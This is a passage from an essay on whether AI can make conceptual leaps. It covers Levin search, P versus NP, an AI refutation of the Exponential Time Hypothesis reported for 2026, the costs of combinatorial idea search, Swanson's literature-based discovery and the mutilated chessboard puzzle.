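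The record for multiplying very large matrices shows how this approach later fared. The time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians have been lowering the upper bound on ω since 1969. According to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a Google DeepMind optimiser lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in August 2026. About two months later, OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. Optimisers of this kind remain useful where a computer can score each candidate, but the most important results of late 2026 came from models that write whole proofs.

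### A search that finds everything

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that is, apart from a constant factor, as fast as any possible method. It needs only a quick way to check an answer. The search represents every possible program as a string of bits, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. In round i, it runs every program of length L up to i for 2^(i − L) steps and checks whatever the program prints.

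Round i takes at most 2^i steps, because the shares 2^(−L) of all the programs add up to at most 1. Suppose some program of length L prints a correct answer in t steps, including the time to check it. It succeeds in the first round where 2^(i − L) is at least t, and in that round 2^i is less than 2 × 2^L × t. The rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 2 × 2^i steps in total, so the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2^L × t steps.

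The factor 2^L does not grow with the size of the problem, but it becomes impractically large as programs get longer. It is about a million for a program of 20 bits and about 10³⁰¹ for one of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 typed characters.

For any finite answer, at least one program finds it, even if only by printing it. So if a computer can check an idea, as it can check a proof in Lean, some search is certain to find it. Anyone who says that search would never have found a particular proof can only mean that the search would have taken too much computation.

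### Three things a sceptic might mean

Given enough computation, search can therefore reach conceptual leaps, at least those that a computer can check. For other ideas, the difficulty is recognizing a good one. A program that typed out every possible paragraph would eventually type a good statement of natural selection, but in 1838 nobody could have written an evaluator to pick it out.

A more careful sceptic might say that no feasible search through a fixed space would find such a leap. This is plausible and sometimes demonstrably true. Mathematicians have wondered since about 1950 how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years they knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to five by finding a network of 1,581 points that four colours cannot cover, and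 Jaan Parts later reduced the network to 509 points. OpenAI raised the limit to six in 2026, and Gasarch (2026) admits in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that he assumed its model had done a clever search for a larger network.

The proof shows that if any five-colouring exists, then a mathematically well-behaved one exists too. It then shows that no well-behaved one exists, so there is no five-colouring at all. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, calls this a clear case of search reaching its limits. He adds that the proof took the old idea of considering only well-behaved colourings and used it in a new way, to settle the question for all colourings.

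Some limits on what search can find are theorems. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) gives the example of P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science. Theorists imagine computers with a magic subroutine that instantly answers certain questions. P equals NP with some of these subroutines but not with others. A method of proof that works the same way whichever subroutine is present therefore cannot settle the question, however long anyone searches with it. But such a theorem applies equally to people and machines, and only as long as they use the methods it covers.

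The sceptic might also mean that a true leap cannot be described as a search. This claim is empty until someone says what would not count as a search. *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) turns Boden's three kinds of creativity into search procedures. For transformational creativity, it separates the requirements a solution must meet from the assumptions it could drop. A language model first proposes a new set of assumptions, then looks for solutions under them. Changing the assumptions thus becomes a search too, through sets of assumptions instead of solutions.

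The procedure has had modest success. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it did better than the other methods on two loosely constrained design tasks, controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge and setting electricity prices. The researchers used a smaller model on 100 tasks that asked for scientific hypotheses, and there the version that kept the rules fixed did best. Models often found a worthwhile rule change but failed to carry its consequences through to the final hypothesis.

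This shows that "search" can be defined broadly enough to include changing the rules, though not that a machine's rule changes are as good as Lobachevsky's. Under that definition, Lobachevsky was searching too, so saying that a machine "only searched" is no longer a criticism. If a sceptic defines search to exclude rule changes, then a machine that changes the rules is doing more than searching.

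That leaves cost as the real issue.

### P versus NP

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. No one knows whether the two classes are the same.

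Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates the limits of search with an imaginary boss at Meta who asks for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. But three billion users can form more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

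In 2006 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained why he believed that P and NP are different. If they were the same, he wrote, there would be "no special value in 'creative leaps'", because solving a problem would be fundamentally no harder than recognising the solution. Most computer scientists agree that they are different, so his remark sounds like support for sceptics about AI.

The P versus NP question does little to settle whether AI can make original conceptual leaps. If P and NP differ, no fast method solves every case of the hardest problems in NP, but many cases may still be easy. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that good tools now solve many practical cases, or come close. The same limit would apply to any computation, so it could by itself separate AI from people only if human thought is not a computation. If P equals NP, leaps would still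 not be easy to find. Levin's search would solve all these problems in polynomial time, but its constant factor is so large that it is useless in practice.

If P equals NP, a computer could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Theorists used to joke that proving P = NP would win all seven of the million-dollar Millennium Prizes. In 2022 Fortnow argued that the world was on its way to the practical benefits of P = NP even without P equaling NP, and he still thinks so. At the time, he thought AI was a long way from even filling in the details of the informal proofs in his papers. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he concedes that in under five years models were finding the proofs themselves. He still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own.

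Aaronson has moved in the opposite direction. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". The two experts posted their latest views eight days apart.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P versus NP is only the question of whether the hard problems need more than polynomial time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi made a stronger conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem from which theorists derive the other hard ones. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition specifies a value for each of up to three variables, and is met if at least one of them has that value. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets every condition.

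Trying all the settings of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that replaces the 2 with the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 100 variables, that reduces roughly 10³⁰ steps to 10²¹, but the growth is still exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that such growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant c greater than zero, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst formulas. A stronger version was that as the conditions get longer, the growth rate of the best possible method gets arbitrarily close to that of 2ⁿ.

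An AI system disproved both. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, or very roughly ten million words. On October 26 OpenAI announced that its own model had found one independently. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's running time as 2 to a power that grows in proportion to

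n × log log n / √(log n),

multiplied by a polynomial. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every positive c. Lean has checked the refutation, with a slightly weaker bound.

The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, a half when n is 2²⁵⁶, and a sixteenth when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that OpenAI's method does plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer will ever hold a formula large enough to benefit. Fortnow expects no version will ever beat the standard programs engineers use for such problems.

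The refutation removed the support for many other results. One of them said that trying every group is essentially the best way to find a group of mutual friends. That may still be true, but the hypothesis can no longer justify it. The best known method for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities, still takes about 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because rewriting the problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables to give a faster method. P versus NP also remains open.

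People soon simplified the proof. Shiva Kintali posted a short version on the day of the announcement. It uses sparsification, a technique that Impagliazzo and Paturi had themselves developed with Francis Zane. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof, as Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Such a proof could have been found at any time since 1999. Mazor and Pass credit the main ideas of their construction to themselves and say that ChatGPT was invaluable in exploring approaches.

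Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) illustrates why experts had been so confident in the hypothesis. It reprints notes that Gasarch wrote about two years earlier. He believed the hypothesis because many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, though he said this was not mathematical evidence, and because it was his opinion. He gave similar reasons for two other assumptions, one about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and one about finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. Anthropic narrowly refuted both in the same month. The first problem can be solved in time n^1.9992, rather than the expected n².

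A large number of candidates does not prove that a search must be slow, though it is easy to assume so. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected to a published proof that SAT needs nearly exhaustive search, because the proof made an unwarranted assumption about every possible method. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, gives a much older example. In 1965 Jack Edmonds wanted to pair off as many points as possible in a network, using only pairs that were linked. He noted that one could list every possible pairing and pick the largest, but the list is exponentially long. He then gave an algorithm that finds the largest pairing without making the list.

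A sceptic who says that a leap lies beyond any feasible search is in a similar position to those who believed the hypothesis. The claim may be right, since the refutation did not reduce the computation that any real search needs, but a huge number of possibilities is not enough to establish it. That takes a proof that covers every method, and such proofs exist. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recalls that Gasarch had planned to start believing that 2.25 was the true exponent for multiplying matrices if nobody improved on it for about 35 days. It had not occurred to him that anyone would prove it, but OpenAI did so on November 24.

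## The argument that there are too many combinations to search

The best-known argument that AI cannot make conceptual leaps also starts from a huge number of possibilities. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. New ideas come from combining existing ideas.
2. The number of possible combinations is astronomically large.
3. Almost all of them are worthless.
4. A machine can find the valuable ones only by trying combinations.
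5. So no machine will find them in a practical amount of time.

Economists were discussing most of this long before language models existed. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) credits the economist Paul Romer with observing that a children's chemistry set allows more combinations of ingredients than there are atoms in the universe. The story goes that when Romer presented such calculations at an early seminar, George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream.

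*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the long-run future of technology, applies this argument to AI, taking the idea from the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl. They argue that however good an AI becomes, beyond some number of components it can no longer search all the combinations efficiently. If each idea can be either in or out of a combination, 266 ideas give about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The US patent office sorts technology into more than 150,000 subclasses, and the number of possible combinations of those has more than 45,000 digits.

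### What it would cost to try them

These totals include combinations of thousands of ideas, but few real ideas combine that many. Darwin, for example, joined Malthus's argument about population to what he knew about breeding. Small combinations are therefore worth counting separately.

Suppose there are 100,000 concepts. They make 100,000 × 99,999 / 2 pairs, or about 5 billion. If a language model uses 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) on each pair, at one dollar per million tokens, each pair costs a tenth of a cent.

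| Concepts combined | Number of combinations | Cost of trying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 billion | $5 million |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | $167 billion |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | $4.2 quadrillion |

A large AI company could easily pay to try every pair of concepts. Trying every triple would strain even the largest, and trying every combination of four would cost more than the world economy produces in thirty years. So the argument fails for pairs. For four or more concepts, it looks very strong if the only way to find a good combination is to try them all.

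The price for pairs is probably too low, though. A list of a million concepts would make 500 billion pairs and cost $500 million to search. A thousand tokens may also be too few to see how two ideas are related. Malthus's readers had far longer with his essay, and hardly any of them thought of natural selection. Claude wrote 14 million tokens to find the core of its method for 3-SAT, and spending that much on each of the 5 billion pairs would cost $70 billion.

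Someone also has to pick out the good ideas. Suppose one pair in 100 million is valuable, so 50 are. A judge that recognises all 50 but wrongly approves 1% of the rest will also approve 50 million bad ones. A person who spent ten minutes on each approved pair would need more than 4,000 working years, and only about one pair in a million would be good.

Adding judges helps if their mistakes are independent. A second judge with the same error rate would cut the 50 million to 500,000, a third to 5,000 and a fourth to 50, when half the surviving ideas would be good. The later judges would have little to read, because each sees only the ideas the one before approved. But four copies of the same model are likely to approve the same bad ideas, in which case the fourth adds almost nothing.

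### Daydreaming

Gwern proposed running this kind of search anyway, in the essay where he attributed the models' lack of discoveries to their lack of idle thought. He started from the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become active when a person isn't concentrating on anything and unrelated ideas pop into their head. His example is the weak pun that you can buy kohl, the eye make-up, at Kohl's, the American department store.

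He guesses that the brain keeps retrieving two random memories and thinking about them briefly, and that the result reaches consciousness only if it is interesting. He describes this as a combinatorial search over the brain's store of facts and skills. If he is right, human insight comes from the same process that is supposed to be hopeless for a machine. He admits he does not know how the brain produces insights and offers this process as an example of what an answer might look like. His evidence is mostly introspection, such as his impression that he has few stray ideas while working hard and many more when he takes a break.

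The version for language models has four steps:

1. A program draws two passages at random from a database.
2. A model acting as generator looks for a link that is not obvious. Its instructions suggest asking, for instance, whether the two passages describe the same problem in different fields, or whether they contradict each other.
3. A model acting as critic scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
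4. The program adds the best results to the database, so that later draws can combine them with something else.

The scheme depends on judging being easier than generating, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one. But a search that keeps whatever the critic rates highly will also find bad ideas that the critic overrates. Gwern calls the process "dangerously self-adversarial" and wonders whether something outside the loop should check the results before the program saves them.

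He doubts that anyone could make the search much cheaper by drawing only relevant passages, since the most distant connections may be the most important. A pair of passages that led nowhere may also be worth retrying once the database has changed. He guesses from the human example that the search could cost up to twenty times as much as normal use, though elsewhere in the essay he allows for a hundredfold increase per task. He still expects AI companies to pay for it, because they could train small, cheap models on the discoveries. Rivals who copy a model by asking it questions would miss these discoveries because they would not know what to ask.

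Researchers have since tried parts of the idea. *ReMIND* (2026) describes a system with a "wake" module and a "dream" module. Both are asked to compare or connect the same two concepts, such as the periodic table and tarot cards. The only difference is that the dream module runs at a higher temperature, which makes it pick unlikely words more often. People still choose the pairs of concepts.

*Interrupting the Loop* (2026) reports on models that received no task and kept reading and extending their own output. Within a few hundred tokens the text degenerated and did not recover. When the program changed the subject at regular intervals, other models judged the output more surprising and better connected. This is some support for Gwern's random draws, although the judges were also language models. The same study tested a different way of choosing words, which roughly doubled the share of four-word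 sequences that did not appear in the training text but made no detectable difference to the ideas inside the loop. New wording is easy to produce and measure, but it is a poor guide to whether an idea is new.

In 2025, Gwern could still write that language models had made no major breakthrough despite tens of millions of serious users. By December 2026 that was out of date, because models had disproved the unit distance conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already considered these problems important, so daydreaming over random facts was not necessary for a breakthrough. At 1,000 tokens a pair, the 14 million tokens that Claude wrote on 3-SAT would have covered 14,000 pairs of facts, or fewer than three in every million.

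His explanation could still be right about connections that nobody asks for, such as the unnoticed medical cure in Patel's original question. The closest recent case is Claude's match between gravitational-wave memory and the distorted images of galaxies, but a person had told it to look for similar pictures.

### Why growth can continue when most combinations are bad

If almost all combinations are worthless, it may seem odd that technology has kept improving. Economists have explained this in two main ways.

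Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plants to get better ones. Each success becomes an ingredient for later attempts. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model by starting with 100 ideas and assuming that 1% of pairs are any good. The 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untried pairs, which yield another 61. Growth looks fairly steady for a few rounds, but by the sixth round there are about 153 million new pairs to test.

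If each test costs a million dollars, the entire US economy of 2020, at $21 trillion, could pay for only 21 million tests a year. Once there are more untried pairs than that, progress depends on how many tests people can afford, and the number of pairs no longer matters. At a 1% success rate, 21 million tests would still produce 210,000 good ideas a year. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by our ability to turn a glut of possible ideas into usable ones. In his model, growth continues even though nobody comes close to searching the whole space.

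Choosing which pairs to test isn't essential, given enough time. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) modelled people who combine or modify the goods around them, and found that this process is certain to produce a very long period of slow change and then a sudden takeoff. They use this to explain the Industrial Revolution. On their account, the process had been running for at least 200,000 years by then, so the result gives little support for blind tinkering as a practical way to find ideas.

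The illustration's weak point is its fixed 1%, because good ideas might get rarer as people use up the easy ones. Jones allows for this by giving every combination, or "recipe", a random value and supposing that people use only the best recipe they have found. After K random draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K, whatever distribution the values come from, so new records become rarer. If the values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it takes on average about six tries to beat a value of 1 and more than three million to beat a value of 5.

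But the number of recipes grows extremely fast too. With N ingredients, each either in or out, there are K = 2^N recipes. Suppose the chance that a recipe is worth more than x is e^(−θx), where θ is a constant. The best value found so far, Z, sits roughly where that chance equals 1/K:

e^(−θZ) = 1/2^N, so Z = N × ln 2 / θ.

Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and the best is worth about 6.9/θ. Twenty make about a million, and the best is worth about 13.9/θ. Doubling the number of ingredients doubles the value of the best recipe, even though nearly all the extra recipes are bad. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the value of the best recipe also grows by 2% a year. If recipe values follow a bell curve instead, it grows by 1% a year.

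The result depends on how quickly recipes become rarer as they get better. Jones shows that for some distributions growth speeds up without limit, and for others the best recipe improves by a fixed amount each year, so percentage growth falls toward zero. Nobody knows the true distribution, but Jones tests one prediction, that the yearly number of valuable new ideas must keep rising to sustain steady growth. Counts of patents and academic papers have risen substantially.

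Jones, however, assumes that evaluating recipes costs very little. Adding a twenty-first ingredient creates about a million more recipes, and his researchers learn the value of every one. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* interprets this as a free first sort, after which researchers spend money only on the promising recipes. If every recipe cost something to assess, growth would slow down, because no budget grows as fast as 2^N, the number of possible recipes from N ingredients.

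The essay cites the French mathematician Henri Poincaré as a precedent for sorting combinations without examining each one. He wrote that a lifetime would not be long enough to examine every combination, and that an inventor doesn't have to, because "sterile combinations do not even present themselves". He compared the inventor to an examiner who sees only candidates who have passed an earlier exam. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect this ability to weaken as knowledge accumulates, slowing progress, though in their model progress never stops. They doubt that AI can solve the problem in the long run, though it could speed up the search for a while in some fields. In their model, AI also gives researchers access to more of what others know, and that benefit does not run out.

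In all of these models, what matters for both people and machines is whether they can skip most of the bad combinations with little effort, as Poincaré thought his own mind did.

### Joining what nobody has joined

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, spent 25 years on a practical way to avoid searching all the combinations. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) point out that as the literature grows, scientists split into specialties small enough for one person to follow. The number of possible connections between specialties then grows much faster than the literature. They called this a combinatorial explosion of unnoticed logical connections, more than scientists could take in, and argued that useful information could lie undiscovered among them.

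They looked for two groups of papers, one showing that A affects B and the other showing that B affects a disease, C. If the two groups never cite each other and no third paper cites both, probably nobody has considered whether A affects C.

Swanson's first example, in 1986, was Raynaud's disease, in which cold shuts down the blood supply to the fingers. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes the steps. A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. Swanson then searched papers on blood that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. He suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

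Doctors then tested the idea on 32 patients, as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports. Some took fish oil and the others olive oil, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. After six weeks the patients on fish oil could stand the cold for a median of 46.5 minutes before an attack, up from 31.3. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the eleven on fish oil and one of the nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's resulted from another disease did not benefit. The trial was small, but the prediction it tested had come from reading alone.

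In 1988 Swanson listed eleven indirect links between magnesium deficiency and migraine. For example, magnesium can inhibit a wave of disturbed activity that spreads across the surface of the brain and may play a part in migraine. By 1996 more than twelve research groups had reported that migraine patients had low magnesium or improved when they took it.

The magnesium link was not entirely new, though. In 1973, a German doctor named Vosgerau published a paper about ten patients whose migraine attacks stopped quickly after magnesium injections. Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, found that it had only two citations in 15 years. After his own 1988 paper mentioned it along with two other papers, the three collected about 57 citations in ten years, and all but two of the citing papers also cited Swanson. He thought doctors might have ignored Vosgerau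 because nobody in 1973 could say how magnesium would work. Swanson had therefore supplied possible mechanisms for a claim Vosgerau had already made. By the historical standard that people apply to language models, this would count as a rediscovery, although patients had gone without the treatment for 15 years.

Swanson also calculated the size of a complete search. The official list of medical subject headings in 2002 had 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances, which make more than 300 million pairs. At a tenth of a cent per pair, a language model could now consider all of them for about $300,000.

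He tried such a search on a small sample. Using randomly chosen terms, with migraine and magnesium added as a known case, he checked 846 pairs against papers from 1965 to 1987. For nine pairs, he found papers that hardly anyone had followed up or cited, and five of those pairs came from the purely random part of the sample. He called the method more or less mindless. Even if the rate across the whole table were only a tenth as high, there would be well over 100,000 neglected pairs, and someone would have to decide which of them mattered.

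Following links from A to B to C reduces that number less than one might hope. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, built a network of medical terms from nearly 13 million records, connecting two terms whenever the same record mentioned both. Some terms are very common, such as "blood", which appeared in 17.5% of the records. Even a term with few connections is usually linked to at least one of these common terms, so it reaches most of the network within two steps. Indirect links are therefore abundant, and the difficulty is deciding which are worth examining.

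Wren then checked how Swanson's discoveries would have ranked. When he sorted candidates by the number of intermediate terms they shared with the disease, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium came 166th for migraine. His own measure, which favours specific connections over general ones, ranked both lower, at 1,512th and 458th. He also disputes that Swanson found the links by an open-ended search from the disease outwards. If Swanson already had fish oil in mind, he did much of the pruning in his head.

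Better filters improve the results considerably. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a program that learned from examples which links between terms express a real relationship. Using only records from before 1988, the program cut the concepts connecting migraine to possible treatments from 2,898 to 61, and magnesium came first on the resulting list. The researchers knew which answer they were looking for, which makes the test easier than a real search. Still, the set of possible pairs was much the same as before, so the improvement came largely from the filter.

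### Trying blindly and trying whole

The claim that new ideas come from old ones is the safest part of the argument. Jones cites evidence that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades. The argument is surely also right that most combinations are worthless. But as Weitzman's model illustrates, people can still find good ones, as long as they don't need to find them all.

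A good enough guide turns an impossible search into a short one, so the argument is wrong to assume that a machine has to try combinations blindly. Swanson's method is a crude guide that anyone can follow with a library database. Language models have a far richer one, because training on text gives them a sense of which things are related. Sanderson's worry that such a guide favours likely connections over distant ones is a serious objection, but it concerns the quality of the guide, not the number of combinations.

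The argument also assumes that a machine must try each combination all at once. Gwern explains that his loop draws only two items at a time because, once the program has stored a useful pair as a single idea, a later draw can join it to a third item. The result covers three concepts without the program having to search all the triples. In Simon's example, a burglar can likewise open a safe one dial at a time because each dial clicks at its correct setting.

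Discarding bad combinations early can make the search much cheaper. If a perfect critic keeps only the 50 good pairs out of the 5 billion, the second round combines each of them with the 100,000 original concepts and with one another. That makes about 5 million new combinations, which cost about $5,000 to try. They include every triple that contains a good pair and every combination of four made from two good pairs. Trying all the triples directly would cost $167 billion.

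If the critic wrongly approves 1% of bad pairs, the database instead holds about 50 million junk ideas, which make more than 10¹⁵ new pairs. The second round would then cost about $1.25 trillion, more than seven times as much as trying every triple. Using four critics with independent errors would bring the cost back down to around $10,000. The cost of building up from pairs therefore depends almost entirely on the critic.

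A critic can also be too strict. Building up to a larger idea works only if at least one pair inside it already looks worth keeping. Gwern suspects that combinations with no interesting part are too rare to worry about, but he gives no evidence. Some good ideas may need three or four pieces in place before any of them makes sense, and a critic that rejects everything without an obvious use would reject those pieces. Mathematics has the same problem. Lean can check every step of a proof, but it also accepts theorems that are true and pointless, so something still has to choose which ones to build on.

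## How a new representation can replace a long search

Storing good pairs and building on them shortens a search without changing its basic steps. Sometimes even the best route made of those steps is far too long, and it is better to describe the problem in different terms. These terms, the problem's representation, determine which steps a solver can take. The usual example is the mutilated chessboard, a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. The task is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard.

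Most people start by laying dominoes. The cut board has 108 places where a domino could go, and there are about 10²⁷ ways to pick 31 of them. Filling the board from one end and backing up when stuck is much quicker but still takes a long time. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon's *In Search of Insight* (1990) reports that a computer needed 758,148 placements to establish by exhaustive search that no covering exists. At one domino a second, a person would need almost nine days without sleep.

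Thirty-one dominoes cannot cover a chessboard that is missing two opposite corners. Neighbouring squares always have different colours, so each domino covers one black square and one white, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so if the missing corners are white, 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain. This proof doesn't require trying any placements, and it also works on a board a million squares wide.

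The colouring reduces the board to two counts, 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and ignores where the squares are. Ralph Gomory proved that dominoes can always cover the rest of the board if one missing square is black and the other white, so the counts are enough to decide every case with two squares missing. With more squares missing, equal counts don't guarantee a covering. Removing both neighbours of a corner square and two squares of the corner's colour from elsewhere on the board leaves 30 of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner.

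Shmuel Winograd found a proof that doesn't use colour. The top row of the cut board has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. These leave an odd number of that row's eight squares, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the third row, and so on. An odd number of vertical dominoes crosses each of the seven boundaries between rows, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. By the same reasoning on columns, the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The total number of dominoes must therefore be even, but covering the board's 62 squares takes 31.

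John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used the mutilated checkerboard puzzle to explain what makes a solution creative. *Creative Solutions to Problems* (McCarthy, 1999) counts a solution as creative if it involves concepts absent from both the statement of the problem and the general knowledge surrounding it. This definition depends only on the solution, so it applies equally to people and machines. *The Mutilated Checkerboard in Set Theory* (McCarthy, 2001) describes a square as a pair of numbers from 0 to 7 and a domino as a set of two adjacent squares. This formal version doesn't include colour, so a solver has to define it, for instance by calling a square white if its two numbers add up to an even number. The missing squares, (0, 0) and (7, 7), are then both white. Farmer calls this kind of gain, from a form that exposes hidden structure, "representational grounding".

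McCarthy's definition is weakest where it relies on "general knowledge", because real chessboards have colours. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) found that chess players solve the puzzle more often than other people but report less of an "Aha!". They already know that opposite corners are the same colour. The same proof may feel like a leap to one solver and be close to a reminder for another.

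### Bread and butter

Kaplan and Simon studied why people find the colouring argument so hard to think of. One of their volunteers, a graduate student in chemical engineering, worked on the puzzle for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it, because he was searching among arrangements of dominoes rather than considering the colours of the squares.

Different groups got different boards. One board was blank, one had the usual colours, one had the words "black" and "pink" on alternating squares, and one had "bread" and "butter" instead. People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle nearly twice as fast as those with the blank one, and needed fewer hints. Odd words make people wonder why they are there, whereas the usual colours are easy to take for decoration.

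The most useful habit was noticing what stayed the same across failed attempts. Someone who lays 30 dominoes and has two squares left will find each time that those squares are the same colour. Kaplan and Simon called this the Notice Invariants heuristic, and it helped people with or without hints.

They concluded that solvers search at two levels. A person first looks for an arrangement of dominoes. When that keeps failing, the person looks for a better description of the puzzle, then returns to arranging dominoes, with the answer now only a few steps away. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* calls this the "nothing special" approach, because it treats insight as ordinary problem solving in a huge or ill-defined space.

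*Search and insight processes in card sorting games* describes Ohlsson's rival theory as also growing out of the idea of search. In this theory, people get stuck because they group the parts of a problem badly or follow rules that nobody gave them, and insight comes from undoing one of these mistakes. The two theories differ over what makes such problems hard, but in both the solver ends up with a new description of the problem.

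A search for descriptions might seem to need a description of its own, and then another above that. In *Thinking and Reasoning Lecture 4* (2016), the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke argues that this is a problem for Kaplan and Simon, because the upper level must differ from the lower one to stop the regress, but their theory holds only if the difference doesn't matter. He also thinks that noticing invariants works by shifting attention, which sounds more like the sudden reorganisation that Gestalt psychologists described in the early twentieth century than like a search.

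The regress seems avoidable, because a fixed habit such as looking for what never changes needs no further search above it. A programmer could write a program that lists the features of each failed attempt and keeps those that appear every time. But the program can only keep features on its list. If nobody put colour there, the program will not find it even after a thousand failures, so Vervaeke is right that the two-level account leaves a good deal unexplained.

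### Where even a perfect guide fails

In 1964 McCarthy proposed the puzzle as a hard test for theorem-proving programs, and he suspected that the usual methods would never solve it efficiently. Mathematicians later proved this for one of those methods, resolution, which underlies the standard programs for problems like 3-SAT.

Resolution starts from a list of conditions. For the chessboard, each of the 108 places where a domino could lie gets a variable that is true if a domino lies there. The conditions require at least one domino on every square and forbid two on any square. Resolution has one rule, which derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". A proof that the board has no covering is a chain of these steps that ends in a contradiction.

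Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved in 2001 that for a board with 2n squares on each side, every resolution proof has at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c greater than zero. Michael Alekhnovich independently proved a weaker bound of 2^(c√n). If c were 1 in the stronger bound, a proof for a board 200 squares wide would need at least about 10³⁰ steps.

These theorems cover every possible resolution proof, including the shortest. Guidance can keep a search from taking wrong turns, but even a perfectly guided search would have to go through every step of the shortest proof. So although P versus NP remains unsolved, people have proved that this kind of search cannot work on large boards, however good its guidance.

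The puzzle itself is easy for a computer. Covering the board means pairing each square with a neighbour, and Edmonds's pairing algorithm can quickly decide whether that is possible. The difficulty comes from the language of resolution, which can describe particular dominoes in particular places but has no short way to count them.

Counting makes the proof short. Each possible domino position has a variable that is 1 if a domino lies there and 0 if not. Every black square has at least one domino on it, which gives 32 inequalities, and every white square has at most one, which gives 30. Each domino covers exactly one black square and one white square, so adding the first set shows that there are at least 32 dominoes. Adding the second set shows that there are at most 30, which is a contradiction. A proof system that allows adding inequalities therefore needs only about as many steps as the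 board has squares.

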